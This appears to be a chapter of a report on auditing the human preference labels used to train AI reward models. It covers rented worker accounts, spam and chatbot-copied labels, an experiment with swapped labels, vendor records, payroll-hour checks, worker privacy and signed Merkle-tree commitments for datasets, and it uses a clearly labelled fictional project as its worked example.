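These claims need some caution because people in this market lie to each other. One seller took $100 from a reporter for an account, asked for another $50 and never delivered. Some advertisements are probably scams, so counting them would overstate the number of working accounts. But the market isn't tiny. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups illicitly selling access to AI-training accounts.

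Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity, monitors behaviour, and deactivates accounts after investigating suspicious activity. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that some of these checks work, but an identity check at registration can't detect someone who passes it and later gives another person their password.

The main problem for an auditor is that a pseudonymous identifier stands for an account, not a person. If one person ran 40 of the fictional vendor's 400 accounts, the records would still show 400 workers, and all 40 licence checks could be genuine. A count of workers' countries can be wrong for the same reason. People who rent accounts may be competent, and one applicant said he was experienced in maths, chemistry and biology, but the developer has no evidence of it. Payment records and time logs can expose some of these arrangements, for instance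 if payments for many accounts go to the same wallet.

### Spam and work outside a worker's expertise

Some projects may never have had the experts they advertised. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc. into "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that trained Google's AI systems. According to internal documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". A former manager said that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-generated text.

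Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, because a vendor can receive a lot of spam and still deliver fairly clean data if its filters work. To check, an auditor would have to compare what workers submitted with what the customer received.

Qualified workers may also be asked to rate responses outside their expertise. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company whose contractors evaluated responses from Google's Gemini. Under earlier guidelines, contractors were to skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or maths, to rate them. The new guidelines reportedly read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized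 domain knowledge." Contractors were instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of expertise. If the notes stayed attached to the ratings, Google could have used them to filter or discount those ratings. Without the notes, a lawyer's guess about a medical answer would look the same as a doctor's judgment.

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, on casilli.fr, reproduces a Guardian article in which a GlobalLogic worker described choosing the response that best followed the guidelines. Google disputes that such ratings train its models, saying that quality raters help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. If that is right, the ratings would matter to a claim about how Google tested Gemini but not to one about who trained its reward model. An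 auditor needs lineage records to tell how the ratings were used.

Workers at more than one vendor have complained about unsuitable tasks. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% of whom said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. A union that campaigns for these workers took part in the survey, and the workers judged their own training, so the 87% figure shouldn't be read as an error rate. It does suggest that a worker's general credentials are a poor guide to their fitness for a particular task.

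### What bad labels do to a reward model

Wu tested whether bad labels produce a reward model that visibly fails its evaluations. Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons after randomly swapping the winner and loser in some of them.

With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who looked at accuracy alone could easily miss the swapped labels. Other measures were more sensitive. At the same 10%, the models' preferences flipped on 11% of pairs. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

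A worker who chooses at random picks the better response about half the time, so random choices on 20% of comparisons have roughly the same effect as swapping the labels on 10%. By this estimate, if 80 of the fictional developer's 400 experts had guessed on every task, the reward model would have lost about one point of accuracy. The contractor who doubted that sabotage made much difference may have been right about overall accuracy.

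Wu also tested how well the damaged reward models chose responses. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 responses and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on clean labels then scored the choices. With half the labels swapped, the choices were no better than random ones. But the damaged model's own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so anyone watching only those scores would have thought the choices were steadily improving.

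Replacing people's choices with a chatbot's would have a different effect from random swapping. People and chatbots probably disagree most often when the two responses are close in quality, and Wu found that errors there do more harm. Swapping labels on the closest 30% of pairs flipped the smaller model's preferences on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for the clearest 30%. A chatbot's mistakes may also follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers or for its own style. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model can learn a consistent bias.

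Wu didn't train any of these models on AI labels, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect of copied choices would be. If a chatbot agreed with experts on most pairs and its reasons were good, the reward model might hardly change, or might even improve.

### When the AI's labels are as good

Some researchers argue, with some evidence, that AI labels can be better than human ones. On Prolific, summaries that the classifier identified as AI-written kept 40.1% of the important keywords from the original abstracts, compared with 31.2% for human ones. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) describes a test on the 20 essays where crowd workers' and a language model's empathy scores differed most. Three of the study's researchers judged which score was better without knowing its source, and the majority preferred the model's for 18 essays.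 Careless human scores are especially likely among the largest disagreements, so the result doesn't show that the model's scores would be better on ordinary essays.

Developers who trust AI labels can use them openly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that Skywork gave language models up to eight labelled pairs as examples and nearly the same annotation guidelines as its human workers. It also lists the models, which include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, so readers can decide how much to trust their judgments.

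Undisclosed copying takes that decision away, and it also weakens the evidence that AI labels are good. Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its choices with people's. Suppose a model actually agrees with experts on 75% of pairs, but a third of the supposed expert labels are copied from the model. The measured agreement would be about 83%, because the copied labels always match the model's choices. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) warns of a similar distortion when workers review a model's suggested labels and researchers then use the results to evaluate the model.

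In the MultiPref data, people also apparently shared some standard that GPT-4 lacked. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for GPT-4's answer, two people's choices were still more closely related to each other than either was to a second answer from GPT-4. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but a developer can measure it only with judgments that really came from people.

A claim of human oversight means that a person had the chance to catch a model's mistake, and a chatbot's label doesn't make that true, even if the label is good. In the fictional project, a cardiologist might read a critique that favours response A, ask a chatbot for a second opinion and choose A when it agrees. If the chatbot and the critic run on the same model, they may well make the same mistake, but the record would still show that a cardiologist confirmed the critic's verdict.

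## What data vendors' business records can show

The developer's file may attribute a judgment to a cardiologist, but the vendor probably checked the licence, assigned the task and paid for the time. Vendors keep records of these steps because they have to pay workers, bill customers and handle complaints about quality. An invoice can therefore contradict a developer's claim, even though it wasn't written for an audit.

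### What a vendor has on file

Contracts between vendors and developers usually consist of a master agreement, which sets general terms, and a statement of work, which describes a particular job. Sama's *Master Service Agreement*, for example, leaves the details of the annotation work to separate statements of work. In its terms for British government customers, Appen (2022) likewise defines the statement of work as the document that specifies the services or deliverables. An auditor who gets only the master agreement may learn nothing about the workers. The fictional project's statement of work would show whether the developer asked for licensed doctors or just people "familiar with medicine".

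Moonvalley's contract with its workers, the *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, creates a statement of work each time a worker accepts a project. The statement consists of whatever the platform displayed at that moment, including the quality standards and the pay. If the company later edited the project page without keeping the old version, it would be hard to prove what the worker had agreed to do. The vendor therefore needs to keep a dated copy of every version of the instructions.

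Vendors also collect a lot of information about their workers. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers people who work through Outlier and its sister platform Remotasks, allows the company to collect their education and experience, government ID, completed tasks, IP addresses, and payment and tax details. Scale AI may also take selfies when workers sign up and at regular intervals. It may share workers' names and qualifications with customers, so a developer that doesn't know who judged its data may be able to ask the vendor.

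| Vendor record | Part of the claim | What an auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and statement of work | Who judged; protocol | Whether the developer ordered licensed experts | Describes the order, not the delivery |
| Dated instructions | Protocol; assistance | Whether experts had to read the critique first, and whether they could use chatbots | Workers may not have followed them |
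| Identity and qualification checks | Who judged | Whether a licensed expert opened each account | Somebody else may have used the account |
| Task assignments | Who judged | Whether heart questions went to cardiologists | Same as above |
| Time and activity logs | Protocol; assistance | Whether experts had time to read the critique | Platforms measure time differently |
| Gold-task scores | Who judged; judgments kept | Whether the vendor dropped experts who disagreed with the developer | The answer key may be wrong |
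| Rejected work | Judgments kept | Whether reviewers rejected one kind of judgment | The vendor may have deleted it |
| Invoices and payments | Who judged; protocol | How many people and hours the vendor paid for | Pay may not depend on time |

Rejected work is especially important because the developer may never have seen it. The fictional experts might have made 230,000 comparisons, and the vendor might have rejected 30,000 before delivery. The developer would truthfully report receiving 200,000, and its own filter records would show nothing wrong, even if the vendor's reviewers had rejected the 30,000 for disagreeing with the critic.

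Reviewers can also send a judgment back for the worker to redo. Labelbox's annotation platform logs each acceptance, rejection and rework, with the time and the email address of the person responsible, according to the company's *Export glossary*. This log could show that a worker changed a judgment only after a reviewer rejected it.

Vendors' records usually contain little information about which model the judgments trained, because vendors' involvement tends to end once they deliver the data.

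### Following a row down the chain

The company that bills the developer may not know who the workers are. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* lists at least 30 companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The list relies on public information, so it is probably incomplete.

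Microsoft hosts its own crowdsourcing platform, the Universal Human Relevance System, which connects to vendors such as Appen and Clickworker. A developer with this arrangement could hold the task logs while the vendors hold the records of identity checks. Under its federal software contract, by contrast, Figure Eight provided an annotation platform but made the customer solely responsible for finding the workers. A platform company in that position could log every judgment without knowing who made any of them.

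Subcontractors may also control some worker records. A business partner of Scale AI can set up a worker's account, and the partner's administrator may then control the information in it. Scale AI tells workers with such accounts to ask the partner if they want to see or delete their data. An auditor might also have to ask the partner for records.

Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, show how confusing outsourced workers' paperwork can be. They helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria request their records from Sama and the outsourcing company Teleperformance. These workers mostly moderated content, but both companies supply labour to large technology firms. Two of the Teleperformance workers had customer service contracts but also moderated content, so an auditor who searched the payroll for "content moderator" would have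 missed them. Two Sama workers at the same location had confidentiality agreements with differently named companies, Samasource Kenya Limited and Samasource Kenya Private Limited.

The chain can continue past the last worker the vendor knows about. AlgorithmWatch calls the trade in rented accounts "chain lengthening" and notes that family members sometimes share an account.

Exporting data can also remove a worker's identity. AWS's *Labeling job output data* describes the files from Ground Truth, an Amazon labelling service that closed to new customers in July 2026. One folder holds each worker's response with a worker ID, the times when the worker accepted and submitted the task, and the number of seconds they actively worked. The final output file has the label, a confidence score, the job name, the date and the entry "human-annotated: yes", but no worker ID. The entry only separates human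 labels from AWS's automated ones, so a label that a worker copied from a chatbot would still be marked "yes". Amazon's tool for having people evaluate model responses also records worker IDs and times, according to AWS's *Understand the results of a human evaluation job*.

Labelbox makes the worker's email address optional in an ordinary project export. An export of the data attached to a model run can show which rows the developer assigned to training, but it always omits the worker's email address and the time spent.

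For comparison 81442 in the fictional dataset, a complete trail might run as follows:

1. The developer's training file links row 81442 to a label ID.
2. The platform's project export links the label ID to worker w-217.
3. The vendor's account list links w-217 to an account at a subcontractor.
4. The subcontractor's files link the account to a named cardiologist, a licence check and a series of payments.

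If the developer dropped the label IDs, the auditor could not use them to trace a label back to the vendor's records, even if the vendor and the subcontractor had kept everything. The auditor could still search the vendor's copy for the same prompt and responses. That should work in this dataset, where only one expert judged each pair, but the match would be ambiguous if five experts had judged it.

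### Do the hours add up?

An auditor can test part of the fictional claim with nothing more than a payroll total. Suppose that the prompt, the two responses and the critique come to 750 words. An expert who reads 250 words a minute needs three minutes to read them, and perhaps another minute to choose and write a reason. The whole project then needs

200,000 comparisons × 4 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 13,333 hours

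This is about 33 hours for each of the 400 experts. But suppose the vendor's records show that it paid for only 5,000 hours. The average comparison then took

5,000 hours × 60 ÷ 200,000 comparisons = 1.5 minutes

In that time, the expert could read only half the text and would have no time left to write a reason. Some experts may have been careful while others rushed, but 5,000 hours is enough for at most 75,000 four-minute comparisons, even if the other 125,000 took no time. If each rushed comparison took 30 seconds, only about 57,000 of the 200,000 could have taken four minutes.

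The result depends on the assumed length of the text. People in the PERSONAJUDGE study typically needed less than 50 seconds for a judgment, so 1.5 minutes might be plenty for short answers. The auditor should use the real word counts before accusing anyone. There are several other innocent explanations to rule out:

| Innocent explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor paid per comparison and later converted the total into hours | A fixed payment per task; logs totalling about 13,000 hours | Hourly contracts; logs totalling about 5,000 hours |
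| The vendor paid for no more than 90 seconds per task | The same paid time for every task; longer times in the logs | Paid times that vary and match the logs |
| The vendor paid only for accepted work | Unpaid tasks in the rejection log | Payments for all 200,000 tasks |
| A second contract covers the missing hours | Another invoice, for different tasks | One invoice that covers every task ID |

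Piece rates are probably the most likely of these explanations. If the vendor paid $2.50 for each of the 200,000 comparisons, it spent $500,000. An accountant who assumed a rate of $100 an hour would record this as 5,000 hours, however long the experts took. That rate is plausible, since Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that pay for specialists can reach $150 an hour or more. But an expert who spent four minutes on each comparison would earn only $37.50 an hour, while one who spent 1.5 minutes would earn $100. Piece rates can therefore explain a strange payroll total, but they also give workers a reason to rush, so the auditor still needs the time logs.

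Unpaid rejected work would explain only part of the gap. Even if the vendor had paid nothing for the 50,000 comparisons the developer discarded, the remaining 150,000 would have taken 10,000 hours.

Unpaid waiting does not explain the gap, because the 13,333 hours cover only reading and judging. It is still a serious complaint about working conditions. In the survey from Communications Workers of America, 66% of data workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. If the fictional vendor paid for waiting or training, the gap would be wider. For example, if 1,000 of the 5,000 hours went to training, the average comparison would have taken 1.2 minutes.

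An auditor can answer many of these questions from time logs if they know what the platform counts. AWS excludes pauses and breaks. Label Studio, HumanSignal's annotation tool, measures "lead time", which includes idle time but leaves out skipped tasks and unfinished drafts. If an expert opened a task, went to lunch for 30 minutes and then judged it in 90 seconds, AWS would record 1.5 minutes and Label Studio 31.5. A few such breaks could inflate the total enough to make a rushed project look careful, so the median time per task is a safer measure.

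The hours can also help an auditor detect shared accounts. Suppose one person ran 40 of the 400 accounts during a six-week project. At four minutes per comparison, that person would have had to work 222 hours a week, more than the 168 hours a week contains. At 1.5 minutes, the figure would be 83 hours, exhausting but possible. An auditor who finds a low average time per comparison should therefore look more closely at who received the payments.

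A payroll total of 13,333 hours would remove the contradiction, but it wouldn't prove that anybody read the critiques. An expert could have pasted each task into a chatbot and left the page open for four minutes.

### Checking workers without exposing them

Workers have good reasons to object to such record-keeping. In October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegations that Outlier tracked people at work with advertising tools from companies such as TikTok and Facebook, required repeated face checks, and ignored workers' requests for their own data. Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says it discloses its practices and gets workers' consent.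 No regulator had ruled when Rijo's article appeared.

An audit doesn't need advertising trackers, and neither the hours test nor a count of workers requires recording anyone's screen continuously. Repeated face checks are harder to judge. Without them, a vendor would intrude less on honest workers but would probably miss more rented accounts. It could repeat the checks less often, or only after something suspicious, such as many accounts paying into one wallet.

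Pseudonymous IDs can protect workers further if the vendor or a third party keeps the key, a separate table that links codes such as w-217 to names. Ground Truth works this way when a customer runs its own workforce through Amazon's login service. The labelling files contain a code, and somebody with access to the user directory can look up the name. An auditor could ask the keyholder how many different people the 400 codes represent, and how many of them held a medical licence when they did the work, without seeing any names.

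This protection isn't perfect. If only one cardiologist in a small town worked on the project, a specialty and a few working times might be enough to identify them. The auditor also has to trust the keyholder's answers or check some of them against the original documents.

Vendors may not keep those documents for long. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. Scale AI keeps verification data for up to two years after a worker last uses its services, unless the law requires otherwise. Teleperformance told one worker helped by Tighanimine and colleagues that it deletes performance reviews, attendance records and system access logs 12 or 20 months after deactivating an account. It told another that Kenyan law requires it to keep employment data for five years. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have to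 keep their documentation for ten years after releasing a model. An auditor who arrived after three years might find the claim about 400 experts, as well as the experts' contracts, but not the logs needed to test the claim.

A vendor can reduce this problem by having an outsider check the records before it deletes them. The outsider might report the number of separate people, the number of valid licences and the median time per comparison. Nobody could repeat the check later, but the vendor wouldn't have to keep passport photos for a decade.

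Workers can sometimes recover records themselves, since the GDPR gives people a right to copies of their personal data. Sama and Teleperformance at first told the workers in Tighanimine and colleagues' study that Kenyan law applied instead, but both provided at least some records after the workers pointed to the companies' European operations. Four of the five workers received a contract or an appointment letter, though the process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025 and they encountered broken links and missing pages. The EU's highest court has also ruled that a company can sometimes refuse even a person's first request as excessive, according to Baker McKenzie's *HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter* (2026).

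Confidentiality clauses can stop workers from sharing what they recover. Sama's agreements covered information about employees and the company's operations, lasted for five years after the job ended, and allowed the company to seek a court order against a worker who disclosed it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a vendor's files can reveal a customer's plans. After Meta announced it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google reportedly cut ties with Scale to keep Meta from learning Google's priorities. The developer and the vendor could use the statement of work to give an auditor confidential access to the vendor's files, and could release workers from their confidentiality duties when they speak to that auditor.

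### The Mercor breach

A vendor that shares no records can still have them stolen. Hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, and Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Unconfirmed reports said the breach might also have exposed customers' datasets.

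*Mercor Data Breach*, by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, cites public reports that put the stolen data at about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. If those figures are right, video and identity documents made up nearly three-quarters of the total. Stolen ID scans and interview videos could help impostors pass later identity checks, which would make those checks less useful to auditors.

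*Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April 2026. Some of the allegations concern the company's own data collection. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that the plaintiffs accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers and sharing the data with clients. Mercor denies wrongdoing, according to the Jerusalem Post. Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, according to a court document that SC Media describes.

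The breach is a good reason not to keep every recording in one place, but a weak reason to discard worker codes, task times and payment totals. Thieves can do much less with a record that w-217 spent eight minutes on a comparison than with the cardiologist's passport. A vendor could store the codes and times separately from the identity documents and delete the documents sooner.

### What the vendor stands to gain

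A vendor's records are separate from the developer's, but the vendor isn't neutral. If it promised 400 experts and supplied 300, its files could prove that it broke the contract. It may also depend financially on the customer whose claim the auditor is checking. Silva finds that a single client can provide between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended its contract with Appen in 2024, and Appen had to cut its costs by $13.5 million.

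A record's value as evidence depends on who would gain by falsifying it. A vendor that bills by the hour gains by overstating its hours, so its invoice for 5,000 hours is strong evidence that it didn't supply 13,333. An invoice for 13,333 hours would be weaker evidence that the vendor supplied that many, so the auditor should check that the money reached the workers, preferably against payslips the workers kept themselves.

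Both companies benefit from the claim that 400 experts took part, so their agreement on that number proves little. Payment processors and identity verification companies can provide a better check because they have their own lists of people, although the vendor is their customer. Logs should be treated more cautiously than payment records, because a vendor could edit its logs after hearing about the audit, possibly without anyone noticing unless it had signed the files at delivery.

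## Hashes and signatures on feedback datasets

If a vendor signs its logs at delivery, it can still alter its own copy later, but the altered copy will no longer match the signature. The vendor can do this without publishing anything confidential by computing a 32-byte hash of the whole delivery, signing the hash and depositing it with a third party.

A fingerprint lodged in this way is a commitment. Cryptographers usually want a commitment to be hiding, so that nobody can work out the contents from it, and binding, so that its maker can't later pass off different contents as the original (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025, *ZKPROV*).

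### From a row to a hash

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and changing a single character gives a completely different result. Two programs that store the same judgment differently will therefore produce different hashes. One might record the fictional cardiologist's time as 510 seconds and the other as 510.0, or one might list the worker before the winner. An auditor comparing only the hashes couldn't tell harmless reformatting from a forged label.

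The vendor should therefore put every row in one standard form first. For JSON, a common text format for structured data, Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, provide suitable rules. The program removes spaces between elements, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5), sorts the field names and encodes the result as UTF-8. A shortened version of comparison 81442 would read:

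```
{"critique":"critique-88","id":"81442","seconds":510,"strength":"slight","winner":"A","worker":"w-217"}
```

Rundgren and colleagues' scheme doesn't remove every difference. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and the scheme leaves both as they are. If a database converts one into the other without warning, the hash changes even though the text looks the same. Whole numbers above about nine quadrillion can also lose digits, so long identifiers should be stored as text.

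A bare hash of a short label reveals the label. If the vendor published the hash of "A", anyone could hash "A" and "B" and see which one matched. Hashing the whole row helps only if most of it is secret. If someone knew everything in the row above except the worker, the winner and whether the preference was slight or clear, they would have 400 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 possibilities to try, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second.

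The remedy is a salt, a secret random value that the vendor adds to the row before hashing it. Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, recommend a new salt of at least 128 random bits for each value. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try even for somebody who knows the rest of the row. The auditor receives the salt with the row and can recompute the hash.

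Fett and colleagues salt and hash each field separately, then sign a record that contains only the hashes. The vendor could use this method to show an auditor the winner, the critique and the time while withholding the worker's pseudonym and licence details. The auditor could still check every field they saw. For the twelve fields in the fictional schema, the salts for 200,000 rows would take up 38.4 megabytes, so storage is not a problem. However, the number of hashes can reveal information. If only workers who admitted using a chatbot had an "other assistance" field, an extra hash would reveal that they had used one. To prevent this, the vendor can give every row the field or add decoy hashes to the rows that lack it.

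### One fingerprint for 200,000 rows

The vendor could hash the delivery as a single file, but then anyone who wanted to check one row would need all of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, use one for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The program hashes each row, hashes the results together in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. With seven rows, the tree looks like this:

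```
             root
           /      \
         k          l
       /   \       /  \
      g     h     i    j
     / \   / \   / \
    a   b c   d e   f
```

Here a to f and j are the hashes of the seven rows. To prove that the fourth row belongs to the tree, the vendor supplies the row, its salt and the hashes c, g and l. The auditor hashes the row with its salt to get d, then combines c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get a root. If it matches the root the vendor signed, the row was in the delivery in exactly this form.

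The proof grows slowly because each extra level doubles the number of rows the tree can hold. Seventeen levels are enough for 131,072 rows and 18 for 262,144, so the fictional dataset needs 18. The proof for comparison 81442 therefore takes 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes. The tree isn't full, so the last few thousand rows need no more than 14 hashes. Proofs for a random sample of 400 rows would total about 230 kilobytes.

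Laurie and colleagues add a 0 byte to the front of each row and a 1 byte to the front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these bytes, someone could present a pair of hashes from the middle of the tree as a row.

Workers could use these proofs too. If the cardiologist kept a copy of row 81442 and its salt, they could check that nobody had switched the winner before delivery. The copy would be better evidence than the cardiologist's memory, because people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they hadn't made.

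### Who signs and who keeps a copy

Governments have started to recommend signatures for this kind of data. ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian government's cyber security centre, published guidance on AI data security with American, British and New Zealand agencies. The guidance advises organisations to use digital signatures to verify training datasets, explicitly including those for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The original version should carry a signature, and anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. The agencies also recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which seems sensible for feedback records that an auditor may want to check in ten years.

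At delivery, the fictional vendor would sign a short statement with the root, the number of rows, the date and the contract number. The vendor should also include a second root for the work its reviewers rejected. The developer would check the statement against the file it received, then sign the statement too. Neither company could then claim that the other had sent or received something different.

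But the two companies might later agree to replace the file and sign again, so they should send the root to a third party, such as a public log, a regulator or an audit firm, which returns a signed and dated receipt. The root is only 32 bytes and tells the third party almost nothing about the data.

A vendor that delivers weekly can add each batch to the same tree and lodge the new root. It can then prove that the earlier rows are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the vendor had also lodged a root when the seven-row tree held only four rows. That earlier root was k, so the vendor needs to supply only l, and anyone can combine the two to get the new root. For 200,000 rows, Laurie and colleagues' formula gives a maximum proof size of 19 hashes, or 608 bytes.

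### A manifest for every change

Once the developer filters the data, it has a different file with a different root. A manifest connects the two. For the step from 200,000 rows to 150,000, it might read:

```
step:       quality filter
input:      root R1, 200,000 rows
code:       version 8e41
settings:   rule 7, minimum quality score 0.6
output:     root R2, 150,000 rows
removed:    50,000 row hashes, each with its score
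signed by:  developer's data team, 14 May
```

An auditor can check this step as follows:

1. Rebuild R1 from the delivered file and confirm that the vendor signed it.
2. Run version 8e41 of the code on those rows with the recorded settings.
3. Build a tree from the surviving rows and compare its root with R2.
4. Look for what the removed rows have in common.

The first three checks could all pass even if the filter were badly biased, because "minimum quality score 0.6" sounds harmless whatever the score measures. Suppose experts rejected the response the critique favoured in 60,000 of the original rows but in only 10,000 of the surviving ones. Then all 50,000 removed rows were disagreements with the critic, whereas a filter that ignored the critique would have removed about 15,000 disagreements.

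An auditor can do part of this work without reading any medical questions. Rows that pass through the filter unchanged keep their salts and hashes. The auditor can therefore compare a 6.4-megabyte list of the original hashes with a 4.8-megabyte list of the surviving ones to confirm that the developer added nothing. The developer has to store each row's outcome, such as "kept under filter rule 7", in a file that accompanies the manifest, because adding the outcome to the row would change the row's hash.

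Some steps can give different results when rerun. If the filter takes a random sample, the manifest needs the random number generator's seed. If a language model assigns the quality scores, a second run may produce slightly different ones, so the manifest needs the model's exact version and a hash of the saved scores. The auditor can check that the saved scores produce R2, then rescore a few hundred rows to see whether the saved scores are plausible.

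The manifest for a merged dataset lists several input roots. A relabelling step should create new rows, each containing the hash of the row it replaces. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly advise storing each lasting update as a new entry with its changes documented. If everyone who turned UltraFeedback into pairs had published manifests, later users could have found out which versions relied on the faulty scores of 10. The agencies also recommend checking the database's certificate each time a training run opens it, and aborting the run if the check fails. That check protects an honest developer from tampering, but an outsider needs other evidence that the model was trained on the committed data.

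### Tools that already do part of this

Software companies have a similar problem, because their customers want to know that a program was built from the code the company published. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reviews several tools the industry developed in response. The table adds two formats for listing a product's components, SPDX and CycloneDX, and the data-versioning tool DVC.

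| Tool | What it provides | What it lacks for individual judgments |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto | Signed records of each step, and a check that the expected parties carried out the steps in order | Ready-made fields for workers, instructions or critiques |
| SLSA | Security levels, and a standard record of how a build produced a file | Any account of what happened before the build |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | A signature on a finished model | The data and steps behind the model |
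| SPDX and CycloneDX | Component lists that can include datasets, with descriptions and hashes | Entries for single rows |
| lakeFS | Version history for stored data | A way for outsiders without access to check the history |
| DVC | A link between versions of data files and versions of code | Row hashes, signatures and a strong default hash |

The developer could put the filter's manifest into an in-toto record with little extra work, because in-toto identifies files by their hashes and allows custom fields. DVC already records much of the same information, but it identifies files by MD5, and researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. An outsider would struggle to forge a match for an existing dataset, but a developer could in principle prepare two versions with the same hash and choose between them later.

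Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel, records the hash of every file that enters or leaves a step and signs the record with a key generated inside a protected area of the processor. Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain backwards. Atlas stores the results in an append-only log. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% overhead to training.

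One of Atlas's two test models was a reranker, which sorts search results. Each of its training records contained a query, a text that matched it and one that didn't. Preference data has much the same structure, so Atlas could probably handle a reward model's training file without major changes. Atlas requires trust in the log's operator and in the hardware, and Spoczynski and colleagues say that supporting the verification of graphics processors is still difficult. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) also use Merkle trees in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* to tie a dataset's sources, processing and licences to a manifest.

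All of these tools work on existing files, so the labelling platform has to salt and hash each row immediately to protect a judgment from the moment a worker submits it. The programming is simple, but a developer probably has to ask for it in the vendor's contract, because the vendor gains little from making its own logs harder to edit.

### An unchanged record can still be false

Hashes and signatures show whose key signed a record and that it hasn't changed since somebody committed to it, but not that the record was true. If the cardiologist had rented out account w-217, row 81442 would still pass every check described so far. ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly warn that content credentials, which are signed records of where a photo or other file came from, give useful context but can't establish whether the content is "true".

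Commitments still make lying harder, because a liar has to fix the false records before knowing what the auditor will compare them with. Suppose the fictional vendor committed to time logs totalling 5,000 hours. If an auditor later calculates that careful work would have taken 13,333 hours, the vendor can't add the missing 8,333 to the logs. The vendor could have invented those hours from the start, but it would then have needed payroll records to match.

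A late commitment loses most of this advantage, because the vendor could edit its files after hearing about the audit and then hash them. A third party's receipt proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not how long it had existed or what it looked like before. The auditor should therefore check the receipt's date against the dates in the rows. If the cardiologist made the comparison in April and the vendor first lodged a root in October, the vendor had six months to change the row. The contract can shorten this period by requiring a new root every day. For an old dataset, a commitment protects only against future changes, so the auditor has to rely more on records outside the vendor's control, such as workers' payslips.

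A vendor could also sign two roots, one for the real data and one for a version altered to look better, and show the auditor whichever was more convenient, since both would pass. A dishonest log operator could help by showing different entries to different readers, which is why Laurie and colleagues say users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The contract can make this kind of fraud riskier by naming one log and one signing key, and by requiring numbered deliveries with exactly one root each. The auditor can then ask the log operator for everything signed with that key and ask the vendor to explain any extra roots. To catch a dishonest operator, the auditor and a regulator can compare the roots they each received for the log itself. If these differ for the same number of entries, the operator has shown them different logs. Lodging every delivery's root with two unrelated organisations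 also helps, since both would have to cooperate in the fraud.

### When a worker asks for deletion

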